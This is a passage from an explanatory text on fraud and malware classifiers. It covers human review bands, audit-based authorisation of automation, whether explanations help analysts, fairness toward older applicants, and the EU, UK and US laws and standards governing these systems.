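Fraud teams have used a form of selective classification for years. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*, describe an online retailer whose model scores each order from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically approves orders that score below 500 (82.1% of the total) and declines those above 617 (3.2%). Analysts review the 14.7% in between, along with some orders that the retailer's own rules flag.

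An analyst can approve the order, refuse it, or pass it to a senior colleague, who may phone the customer. The senior colleague is much more likely to decide correctly, but that review costs far more.

The size of the middle band depends on how many analysts there are. If the retailer had 10,000 orders a day, 1,470 would fall in the band. *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021) reports that analysts took about a minute per decision when they worked without the model's score. At that rate, the band would take 24.5 hours a day to review, or about four people each reviewing for six hours. Two people could review only 720 orders, so the software would have to decide the other 750.

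The cost rule for declining payments can be extended to choose which ones to keep. Let p be the probability of fraud, C the cost of a false decline, L the loss from a missed fraud and c the cost of a review that always gives the right answer. A review is worthwhile when it costs less than the cheaper automatic choice:

c < p × L and c < (1 − p) × C

Suppose declining a genuine payment costs the bank €5, approving a fraudulent one costs €95 and a review costs €1. The bank should then refer payments whose fraud probability is between 1.1% and 80%. If that is more payments than the analysts can handle, the bank can raise the review cost used in the calculation until they can keep up. At €3, the range narrows to between 3.2% and 40%. Review is most worthwhile at a fraud probability of 5%, where approving and declining have the same expected cost.

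Analysts' schedules matter as well as their total hours. In the Brazilian simulation described earlier, half the alerts under one rule expired because the analysts were working at the wrong times of day.

### When is there enough evidence to automate?

A bank also needs evidence that its automatic decisions are good enough. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes that software may approve or block payments only when recent random checks support it. Analysts would decide the rest, even if the model's scores look confident.

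The bank picks a random share of all payments to audit, whatever their scores. Once the results are in, the procedure tests a list of possible cut-offs. For automatic approval, it estimates how much fraud each cut-off could let through, using a cautious upper bound that allows for chance. It then adds an allowance for what may have changed since the audited payments took place:

upper bound on the error rate + (daily allowance × average age of the audits in days) ≤ the bank's limit

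The bank adopts the widest cut-off that passes the test. It runs a separate test of the same kind for automatic blocking, where an error means refusing an honest customer.

The bank has to set the allowance by judgement. Deng proves that data cannot determine it without some assumption about how fast fraud changes. Suppose the bank's newest labels are three weeks old, and yesterday thieves began making payments that look exactly like their victims' own. The bank's records are the same as if the thieves had never started, so no calculation on those records can detect the fraud.

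Deng tested the framework on several public datasets. In one example, which uses online payments, the bank's limit for fraud among approved payments is 2%. The bank has audited 6,643 payments below a certain score and found 85 frauds. The audits are 15 days old on average. The observed fraud rate is 1.28% and the upper bound is 1.91%, so the procedure authorises automatic approval if the allowance is zero. That day the software approved 2,777 payments, and analysts decided the other 490 and audited 308 of the approved ones. The fraud rate among the approved payments was 1.48%.

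That cut-off passed only narrowly. With evidence 15 days old, it would have failed if the bank had allowed for fraud rising by more than about 0.006 percentage points a day. Over the whole test period, the software handled 84% of payments when the bank allowed for no rise, 53% when it allowed for 0.02 points a day, and 5% when it allowed for 0.05.

Auditing more payments doesn't always reduce analysts' workload, because the audits also take time. When analysts audited 5% of payments, their total workload was 27% of all payments. At 10% it fell to 23%, because the extra evidence allowed more automation, but at 30% it rose to 38%.

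A stricter limit on the fraud rate requires more audits. If a bank tests a single cut-off and its audits find no fraud, it needs about 150 audits to be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%, and about 3,000 for a limit of 0.1%. Deng's procedure needs more because it tests many cut-offs repeatedly.

The experiments had no real analysts or audits. Deng simulated the audits on past data and, in the example above, assumed the results came back after three days. Real card disputes often take weeks, so the evidence would be older and support less automation. The limits also apply to the number of frauds, not the money lost. In one dataset, fraud's share of the approved money was about three times its share of the approved payments.

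### Do explanations help the reviewer?

An analyst can't tell from a payment's score of 560 what to look at. Widely used methods such as LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter therefore list the features that raised or lowered the score, for example a new delivery address or a long history with the shop.

Jesus and colleagues had three professional fraud analysts at an online retailer judge 1,300 real orders from the review band, half of them fraudulent. The analysts first saw only the order data, then also the model's score, and finally also an explanation listing the six most influential features.

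| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Honest orders refused | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order data | 62% | 36% | 16% | 60 |
| Data and score | 51% | 25% | 20% | 45 |
| Data, score and LIME | 59% | 27% | 10% | 50 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 57% | 26% | 13% | 43 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 60% | 31% | 12% | 46 |

The score made the analysts about 25% faster, but their accuracy fell to chance. Adding explanations seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy, though Jesus and colleagues found that the gain over the score alone was not statistically significant. The analysts were most accurate when they saw neither the score nor an explanation. That may be because the orders sent for review are the ones the model is least reliable on.

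The experiment is too small to settle much. With 200 orders in the first stage, the margin of error on the 62% is about 7 points either way. The analysts also all went through the stages in the same sequence, so practice or tiredness could explain part of the differences.

Amarasinghe and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same retailer and analysts but made it more realistic. Only 15% of the orders were fraudulent, which is the actual share in the band, and analysts could pass an order to a senior colleague, as they normally can. Each condition had 500 orders. Two new conditions showed random or irrelevant explanations, to test whether any benefit came from the explanation's content or merely from having one.

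They also replaced accuracy with the share of possible revenue lost to the analysts' mistakes, since an analyst who approved every order would be right 85% of the time. For example, suppose the honest orders total €1,000, half of the customers who are refused find another way to pay, and a missed fraud costs three times the order's value. Refusing one honest €100 order then loses €50, or 5%, and approving one fraudulent €100 order loses €300, or 30%. The full measure also counts the future purchases lost when customers leave after a refusal.

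They found no evidence that any of the three methods improved decisions compared with having only the data and the score. This considerably weakens the case for general-purpose explanations, but both experiments involved the same few analysts and one model. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest developing explanations for particular tasks. The security analysts interviewed for *99% False Positives* similarly preferred alarms designed for their own organisation.

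Many studies can't show whether explanations help people make better decisions. Some compare people who have a score and an explanation with people who have neither, so any improvement may come from the score alone. *Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2023) reviewed more than 300 papers and classified 75 of them. Most of the methods were meant to help the people who use a security model, but only 14% of the work tested them on users.

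Explanations may be more valuable to the engineers who build a model than to analysts, because engineers have time to investigate an odd feature and analysts have about a minute. Engineers can use explanations to find, before release, shortcuts the model has learned, as Jacobs and colleagues did with TRUSTEE.

Nadeem and colleagues also warn that explanations can help attackers. A malware author can use a list of influential features to decide what to change, and attackers used this kind of method to choose the pattern for the backdoor attack on Windows malware classifiers described earlier. Explanations can also help attackers copy a model or learn about the people in its training data. A bank can give its analysts detailed explanations and its customers much less detail, but an attacker who can train a similar model can produce his own explanations.

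### Decisions that nobody can review in time

An analyst has no time to review a card payment before it is approved. Reviewing it afterwards can still stop an order for headphones that haven't been shipped, but it is too late for a digital gift card. Asking for a one-time code lets the cardholder decide instead, though this helps little when a scammer has deceived them.

Network attacks leave slightly more time, but an analyst who starts work on an alert after 15 minutes will find most floods already over. People can still make the important decisions beforehand by choosing which automatic responses to allow and how long each one lasts.

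Most homes have nobody to refer a case to. A message that a camera has contacted 400 unfamiliar addresses means little to its owner, who may not know that the camera has software. An internet provider could employ analysts, but if it had a million customers and referred 0.1% of homes each day, they would have 1,000 cases a day to investigate, often without knowing which device was responsible.

A doubtful case on such a device therefore needs an automatic response that does little harm if the detector is wrong. Instead of cutting the camera off, a gateway could let it contact one new address every ten seconds. This would hardly affect an uninfected camera, but a scanning bot would find new victims far more slowly. The gateway could remove the limit after a day of normal traffic. The limit would do little against a bot that relays other people's traffic, which may need only a few connections.

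## What does the law require, and who is protected when the classifier is wrong?

The people who suffer most from a wrong decision usually had no say in choosing the threshold. If a bank declines the shopper's payment for headphones, she can try another card, but if it mistakes her for a criminal and freezes her account, she may be unable to pay her rent. The shop loses a sale and may never learn why. A household whose internet provider looks for infected devices gives up some privacy even if all its devices are clean.

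When a fraud classifier is wrong, the shopper has the most legal rights, because European data protection law covers decisions about individuals. It doesn't cover companies, so a shop run as a company depends mainly on its contract with the payment processor.

### Honest applicants who look suspicious

Fraud classifiers flag some groups of honest customers more often than others. Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022) published the best public data for studying this, the Bank Account Fraud datasets, in *Turning the Tables*. They started from real online applications to open accounts at a large bank, some made by criminals who use stolen or invented identities to get an account, spend its credit limit and disappear. They added noise to protect the applicants, then trained a neural network to generate artificial applications with similar patterns. Each of the six datasets has a million applications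 over eight months, about 1% of them fraudulent.

Jesus and colleagues trained 100 boosted-tree models on the first six months and tested them on the last two. They set each threshold so that the model flagged 5% of honest applicants, a limit banks often ask for. The models that caught the most fraud were more than three times as likely to flag honest applicants over 50 as honest younger ones.

Suppose 10,000 people apply and 23% of them are over 50, as in the main dataset. The model would wrongly flag about 245 of the older applicants, or 11% of the honest ones, and about 250 of the younger applicants, or 3% of the honest ones.

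Fraud is about twice as common among applications that give an age over 50 (1.8%) as among the others (0.9%). Jesus and colleagues suggest that criminals prefer to impersonate older people because banks give them more credit. If so, honest older applicants look suspicious partly because criminals impersonate people their age.

The other five datasets contain deliberate biases, so that researchers can see which kinds cause unfair results.

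| Dataset | Share of older applicants | Fraud rate, younger | Fraud rate, older | Added bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 23% | 0.9% | 1.8% | None |
| I | 10% | 1.1% | 1.1% | Older group is smaller |
| II | 50% | 0.4% | 1.9% | Larger gap in fraud rates |
| III | 50% | 1.1% | 1.1% | Fraud is easier to spot among younger applicants |
| IV | 50% | 0.3%, later 1.5% | 1.7%, later 1.5% | Gap in fraud rates disappears after six months |
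| V | 50% | 1.1% | 1.1% | Fraud is easier to spot among younger applicants for six months only |

A wider gap in fraud rates didn't always make the models less fair. The models were about as fair on dataset II as on the base dataset, which surprised the researchers. On datasets IV and V, where the bias changes over time, the models caught less fraud, and those that did best on the base dataset didn't necessarily do best. A bank therefore can't assume that last year's fairest model is still the fairest.

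These results come from artificial data based on one bank, and they concern new accounts, not payments. They don't show how often banks in general refuse older customers. The researchers work for Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software, though the results do little to promote it.

### What it costs to treat groups equally

If fraud is more common in one group than another, no imperfect classifier can treat both groups equally in every respect. Bayes' rule links the false-positive rate to the other measures:

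false-positive rate = (base rate / (1 − base rate)) × ((1 − precision) / precision) × recall

Suppose, as above, that the base rates are 1.8% for older applicants and 0.9% for younger ones. The table shows what happens when a bank equalises two of the three measures.

| What the bank makes equal | Precision (older / younger) | Recall (older / younger) | False-positive rate (older / younger) |
|---|---|---|---|
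| Precision and recall | 10% / 10% | 50% / 50% | 8.2% / 4.1% |
| Precision and false-positive rate | 10% / 10% | 30% / 61% | 5% / 5% |
| Recall and false-positive rate | 15% / 8% | 50% / 50% | 5% / 5% |

In the first row, honest older applicants are refused twice as often. In the second, thieves who impersonate older people are caught less often. The last row seems the least harmful here, since an honest applicant has the same chance of refusal at any age, although a flag against a younger applicant is less likely to be right. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, a 2022 study of the same kind of fraud, measures fairness by comparing false-positive rates, on the grounds that being flagged is a punishment, but acknowledges that this measure is by no means perfect.

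Hiding the applicant's age from the model may not make its errors fairer. In *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of hiding group membership, using real account applications from a large European bank to which they added artificial groups with known biases. Hiding the group balanced the error rates when the groups differed only in how common fraud was. When fraudsters in one group were better at disguising themselves, hiding it widened the gap in false-positive rates. In that case, honest members of the group were flagged more often and its fraudsters were caught less often.

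Wrong labels can also create a gap between groups in how often a model flags honest people. Pombal and colleagues took two groups with the same fraud rate and relabelled honest training cases in one of them as fraud until its labelled fraud rate was twice the other's. The model then flagged more honest people in that group. A bank could cause the same problem if it labelled everyone its old model refused as a fraudster.

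Banks can also train a model to keep the error rates close between groups, and *FairGBM* (2022) describes a way to do this with boosted trees. On account-opening fraud, the best-performing ordinary boosted trees had a false-positive rate for one group that was about a third of the other's. With the setting that put most weight on catching fraud, FairGBM was fairer than the ordinary trees, and the difference in fraud caught was not statistically significant. Another method made the rates almost equal (a ratio of 98%) but caught only 24% of the fraud, compared with FairGBM's 66%. The amount of fraud a bank misses by making error rates more equal therefore depends heavily on the method, and a bank that tried only the worse one might wrongly conclude that a fair model would miss too much.

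The choice of fairness measure also matters. In *Fair for a few*, Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues (2025) used the base dataset to compare how often a model flags each group, regardless of how many of the flagged people are honest. They consider a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 acceptable. But in their training data 3.5% of older applicants and 1.0% of younger ones were fraudulent, so a perfect detector would flag older applicants about 3.5 times as often and fail the test.

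Yalcin and colleagues found that a standard method for removing bias performed poorly when both fraud and older applicants were rare. Even after they balanced its training data, only 2% of the applicants it flagged were fraudsters. The figure was apparently 77% to 82% for ordinary classifiers, but that is possible only if about half the test cases were fraud, so the results don't seem comparable.

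The results also depend on how "older" is defined. Both studies divide applicants at 50, but the older group makes up 23% of applications in one and 4% in the other. The dataset gives ages in bands, and the studies probably put the band at 50 in different groups.

### When a surname counts as a warning sign

Regulators have found unfair fraud checks at real banks too. In November 2023 the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered Citi to pay $25.9 million for discriminating against Armenian Americans who applied for its store credit cards. Between 2015 and 2021, employees treated surnames ending in "-ian" or "-yan" as a sign of possible fraud, especially if the applicant lived in Glendale, California. Citi put some applicants through extra checks and refused others.

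People made those decisions, but a model trained on their records could learn to do the same. If applications from Glendale were often refused for suspected fraud in those records, the model can repeat the pattern without using the surname.

The EU's highest court considered a similar problem in 2015. A Bulgarian electricity company had put its meters six or seven metres up in a mainly Roma district, where it said people tampered with them, but less than two metres up elsewhere. The court held that the company could justify this only if it had no less harmful way to prevent tampering, and left the final decision to the Bulgarian court. The woman who complained ran a shop in the district but was not Roma. A bank that scores a whole postcode as risky could face the same objection.

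EU law bans discrimination by sex and by racial or ethnic origin in access to services, including banking. It leaves age discrimination in services to national law, so an older applicant's protection depends on the country.

### The right to challenge an automated decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people in the EU the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or "similarly significantly" affects them. There are three exceptions:

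- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and contains suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

Under the contract and consent exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR, the person can give their side, contest the outcome and ask for a human to step in. When a law authorises the decision, that law has to provide the safeguards. The GDPR's preamble names fraud prevention as a purpose such a law may serve. A bank may therefore make automated fraud decisions, but it has to rely on one of the exceptions if Article 22 applies.

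Britain loosened these rules with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act allows most significant automated decisions, as long as organisations tell people about them and let them contest the result and have a human intervene.

Two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice have made Article 22 more important for companies that sell scores. The first, in December 2023, concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

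The case was about credit, but its reasoning might extend to fraud. If a bank nearly always refuses payments that Visa or a payment processor scores as risky, the company that supplied the score may also be making an automated decision. No ruling has settled this for payments.

The second ruling came in February 2025. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, although her credit score was good. The company relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), states that the explanation of the decision must enable her to understand and challenge it.

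The court said that handing over a formula is not enough, because few people could use it. It suggested that the company could tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. For example, the shopper's bank might tell her that it refused the payment because the phone was new and the price was far above her usual spending, and that it would have accepted the payment from her old phone.

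A thief could learn from the same explanation that he needs to get hold of her phone. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains how the court handled the related problem of trade secrets. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to a court or data protection authority, which assesses what the customer may see. The same procedure might work for fraud rules that criminals could exploit, but it is far too slow for everyday refusals.

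### Does a declined payment count?

Whether Article 22 covers a declined payment depends mostly on the consequences. European data protection authorities consider whether a decision seriously affects someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it leads to exclusion or discrimination. They give refusal of credit as an example of a significant effect.

By that test, a frozen account is probably significant, but one refused purchase of headphones probably isn't, since the shopper can quickly pay another way. Some cases fall in between, such as a refused train ticket that makes someone miss a funeral, or a card that a bank declines every week. Each of those refusals may look minor to the bank, which judges payments one at a time.

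The Austrian case is weak evidence that an effect as small as being refused a €10-a-month phone contract is enough, because the questions before the court were about the explanation. Losing access to a phone contract also matters more than its price suggests.

Payment law gives the shopper more practical help. Under the EU's current payment services directive, a bank that refuses a payment order must tell the customer and, if possible, give the reason and explain how to correct any factual mistake. A message that says only "Declined, please contact your bank" does little to help her do that. The duty applies however minor the effect of the refusal, but the bank can withhold the reason if another law forbids disclosure, as money-laundering rules sometimes do.

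### Why most of the EU AI Act doesn't apply

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Developers of these systems must, among other things, check the training data for bias, document the system, allow for human oversight and protect the system against poisoning and evasion. According to Slaughter and May's *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The EU has postponed that date from August 2026.

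Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness but excludes those used to detect financial fraud. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limit this exclusion to systems whose main purpose is fraud detection. Such a system stays outside the high-risk category even when its output feeds into a credit assessment. A tool that checks identity documents or payslips for forgery is a typical example.

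Ordinary payment scoring hardly needs the fraud exclusion, because the list in Annex III is exhaustive and a model that estimates whether a payment is fraudulent doesn't judge whether the customer can repay a loan. Anti-money-laundering systems don't fall under the exclusion, but the European Commission regards them as outside the credit category unless they are also meant to assess creditworthiness. William Fry's *High risk AI in financial services* notes that there is no matching exclusion for life and health insurance. If an insurer uses one system both to price these policies and to detect fraud, the whole system is high-risk.

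The high-risk category relevant to malware detectors is safety components of critical infrastructure, such as water or electricity supply. According to one of the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components. A detector that only monitors a waterworks' network for malware is therefore not high-risk on that ground.

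There are good reasons for leaving these systems out. Fraud and malware detectors need frequent updates, and paperwork before each change would help attackers. Detailed documentation could also leak. Banks and makers of security products have other duties, described below. Missed fraud hurts customers too.

The case against the exclusion is strongest for new accounts. If a model wrongly classifies an honest applicant's payslip as forged and the bank refuses him a loan, the effect on him is the same as that of a bad credit score. But if a credit-scoring model had led to the refusal, he could use the Act's own right to an explanation, and the developer would have had to check the data for bias. The results on older applicants suggest that this check would be useful.

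The cybersecurity exclusion has a similar weakness. A detector that only raises alarms can't stop a pump, but one that blocks traffic automatically can if it mistakes a control command for an attack. Oddly, the Act's rules on evasion and poisoning also mostly don't apply to the classifiers that attackers have most reason to fool.

The exclusion seems reasonable for card payments, where a refusal is usually brief and other rules apply. It is harder to defend when someone is opening an account, because life without one is difficult and the applicant often has no other relationship with the bank.

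### Payment rules that reward good detection

EU law normally requires strong authentication for online payments, meaning at least two kinds of proof, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. A payment company can skip it for low-risk payments only if its fraud rate is low enough.

| Remote card payment up to | Highest fraud rate allowed | Fraud allowed per €100 million of payments |
|---|---|---|
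| €100 | 0.13% | €130,000 |
| €250 | 0.06% | €60,000 |
| €500 | 0.01% | €10,000 |

The fraud rate is the value of fraudulent remote payments divided by the value of all remote payments of that type. For the €230 headphones, the company would have to keep the rate at or below 0.06%. It must also check each payment in real time for signs such as unusual spending, an unfamiliar device or malware. If its rate stays above the limit for two quarters in a row, it must stop using the exemption for that band.

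This gives companies a reason to improve their classifiers, because some shoppers give up when asked for an extra code. But the formula doesn't count false declines, so a company could cut its fraud rate to 0.01% by refusing thousands of honest customers and still qualify.

The EU is replacing its payment directive with a Payment Services Regulation, which will apply directly in every member state. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) reports that the Council adopted its position in late October 2026 and that Parliament's vote is provisionally set for 14 December. The main rules would apply 21 months after the regulation enters into force, probably between November 2028 and January 2029. According to Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, the regulation strengthens the rules on monitoring payments and includes real-time monitoring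 of instant transfers.

Britain already requires payment firms to repay most victims who are tricked into sending a bank transfer.

| | Britain, since October 2024 | EU, probably from late 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Scams covered | Most scams involving a transfer within the UK | Scams in which the criminal poses as the victim's own payment provider |
| Who pays | The sending and receiving firms, half each | The victim's provider, which can sometimes recover money from others |
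| Maximum | £85,000 per claim | The full amount |
| Main conditions | No fraud or gross negligence by the victim, with an exception for vulnerable people | Prompt notice to the provider and a police report, and no fraud or gross negligence |

Suppose the caller from earlier, who claims to be from the shopper's bank, persuades her to send €6,000. Under the new EU rules, her bank would have to refund her if she reported it promptly, but not if the caller had claimed to be a police officer. The Paypers lists investment, romance and fake police scams among those the refund right doesn't cover. A victim who believed a fake police officer was no more careless, so the distinction looks arbitrary to her. The argument for it is that banks have some control over how people impersonate them and almost none over romance scams.

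Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) states that the provider has to prove fraud or gross negligence by the customer. This matters to victims, who rarely have records of what a caller told them.

Refund rules change where a bank should set its threshold. In the earlier example, a model flagged 83 honest transfers for every scam it caught. If holding an honest transfer costs the bank €20, the 83 false alarms cost €1,660. Stopping the scam saves €6,000, but the bank gains financially only if it would otherwise have to refund the victim. Even if it had to refund only half, the €3,000 saved would exceed the cost of the false alarms.

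Stronger refund rights protect victims but may lead banks to stop honest payments more often. British banks can now delay a suspicious transfer for up to four business days, which gives a victim time to reconsider but can also hold up a house purchase.

Under the EU regulation, payment companies will also have to join arrangements for sharing information about suspected fraud. This would help them recognise accounts that receive stolen money, but it could also spread one bank's mistake about an honest customer to other banks. Legal 500 reports that a company must have objective grounds for suspicion before sharing information, and must assess what it receives before using it in decisions about its relationship with a customer. How much this protects customers will depend on whether companies investigate properly or treat the assessment as a formality.

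### American banks and their models

American regulators have moved towards lighter supervision. Under 2011 guidance on "model risk", the risk of losses from faulty or misused models, banks were expected to have models tested by people who had not built them and to monitor how the models performed in use. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026 and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), regulators also withdrew a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering.

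The new guidance is not binding. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the regulators, as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism." A large bank still has its own reasons to test a fraud model, since it pays for many of the mistakes, but it has less reason to count the honest customers it turns away.

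Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* explains that the guidance covers ordinary AI models but not generative or agentic ones. It clearly covers a boosted-tree fraud model but not a language-model agent that investigates payments. A network such as Visa's is harder to classify because it learns by predicting a card's next payment but is used to score payments for fraud.

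European banks face stricter general rules on software. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires them to test system changes before release and manage risks from suppliers. The act doesn't set a standard for fraud models, but it should make untested updates less likely.

### Duties on device makers and security companies

For IoT devices, the most important new law is the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers nearly all products with software or a network connection. Most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to sell devices with secure default settings, fix vulnerabilities and provide security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. They must also limit the harm their products can do to other devices and networks, such as the harm Mirai caused in 2016.

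The Act requires more proof of compliance for products it classifies as "important". Anti-malware software, routers and home security cameras are in the first class of these products, and their makers can do the assessment themselves if they follow the relevant official standards in full. Firewalls and intrusion-detection systems are in the second class and need an outside assessment.

These checks cover the product's security, so they don't set a minimum recall or a maximum false-positive rate. An intrusion detector could pass them and still give its users an overwhelming number of false alarms.

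Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. It isn't obvious whether this rule covers a trick that makes a classifier pass malware. The Act defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and the CERT Coordination Center treated the 2019 Cylance bypass as one. But the Center reported no criminal use of that bypass, so manufacturers might not have to report a similar one today until criminals were using it.

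The main duties won't cover devices already on the market unless their makers substantially change them. Millions of old cameras with weak passwords will stay in use for years, so internet providers will still need detectors.

### A household's traffic

A provider that looks for infected cameras has to inspect traffic, and even without reading the contents it can learn when people are at home from the times when a doorbell, a thermostat and a television are active. EU privacy law protects the confidentiality of communications, including information about who contacted whom, and allows only limited exceptions.

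Under the GDPR's preamble, network security is a legitimate reason to process personal data, but only as far as strictly necessary and proportionate. EU rules on open internet access let a provider block traffic to protect its network or customers' devices, but only for as long as necessary. Cutting off a scanning camera for a day fits that description, but blocking it permanently after one alarm, without telling the owner, probably doesn't.

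These rules favour detectors that collect little. A provider that samples one packet in 1,000 and counts unfamiliar addresses needs much less information than one that stores every connection. Better still, a home gateway can keep its statistics in the house and send out only an alert. The GDPR doesn't apply to an owner's purely household use of the gateway, but it does apply to a manufacturer that collects the data.

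A household whose camera is wrongly blocked has fewer ways to contest the mistake than a shopper whose payment is wrongly declined. The block could count as a significant automated decision if someone relies on the camera, for example to watch over a sick relative, but usually the owner will have to persuade the provider's customer service that the camera is clean.

### Voluntary standards

Standards cover some of what the law leaves out, but they are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. In March 2025 NIST published a revised classification of attacks on machine learning. It divides attacks on classifiers into evasion attacks, poisoning attacks and privacy attacks, the last of which extract information about the training data or the model. It also sorts attackers by what they know and what they can change, and describes the limits of known defences.

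A bank could use these terms in a contract, for instance by requiring a supplier to test against poisoning by someone who controls 0.1% of the training data. A clause that only required the classifier to be "robust against attacks" would be much harder to enforce.

The European standards body ETSI published baseline security requirements for AI systems in April 2025 and later turned them into a European standard. They cover a system from design to the end of its life, including recording where data and models came from, testing before release and monitoring in use. The requirements describe good practice for securing a classifier, but they don't limit how many honest customers a bank may refuse.

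An older ETSI standard for consumer IoT devices shows how voluntary guidance can become law. Its first requirement is that manufacturers stop using the same default password on every device. Britain made this compulsory in April 2024, nearly eight years after Mirai began guessing passwords.
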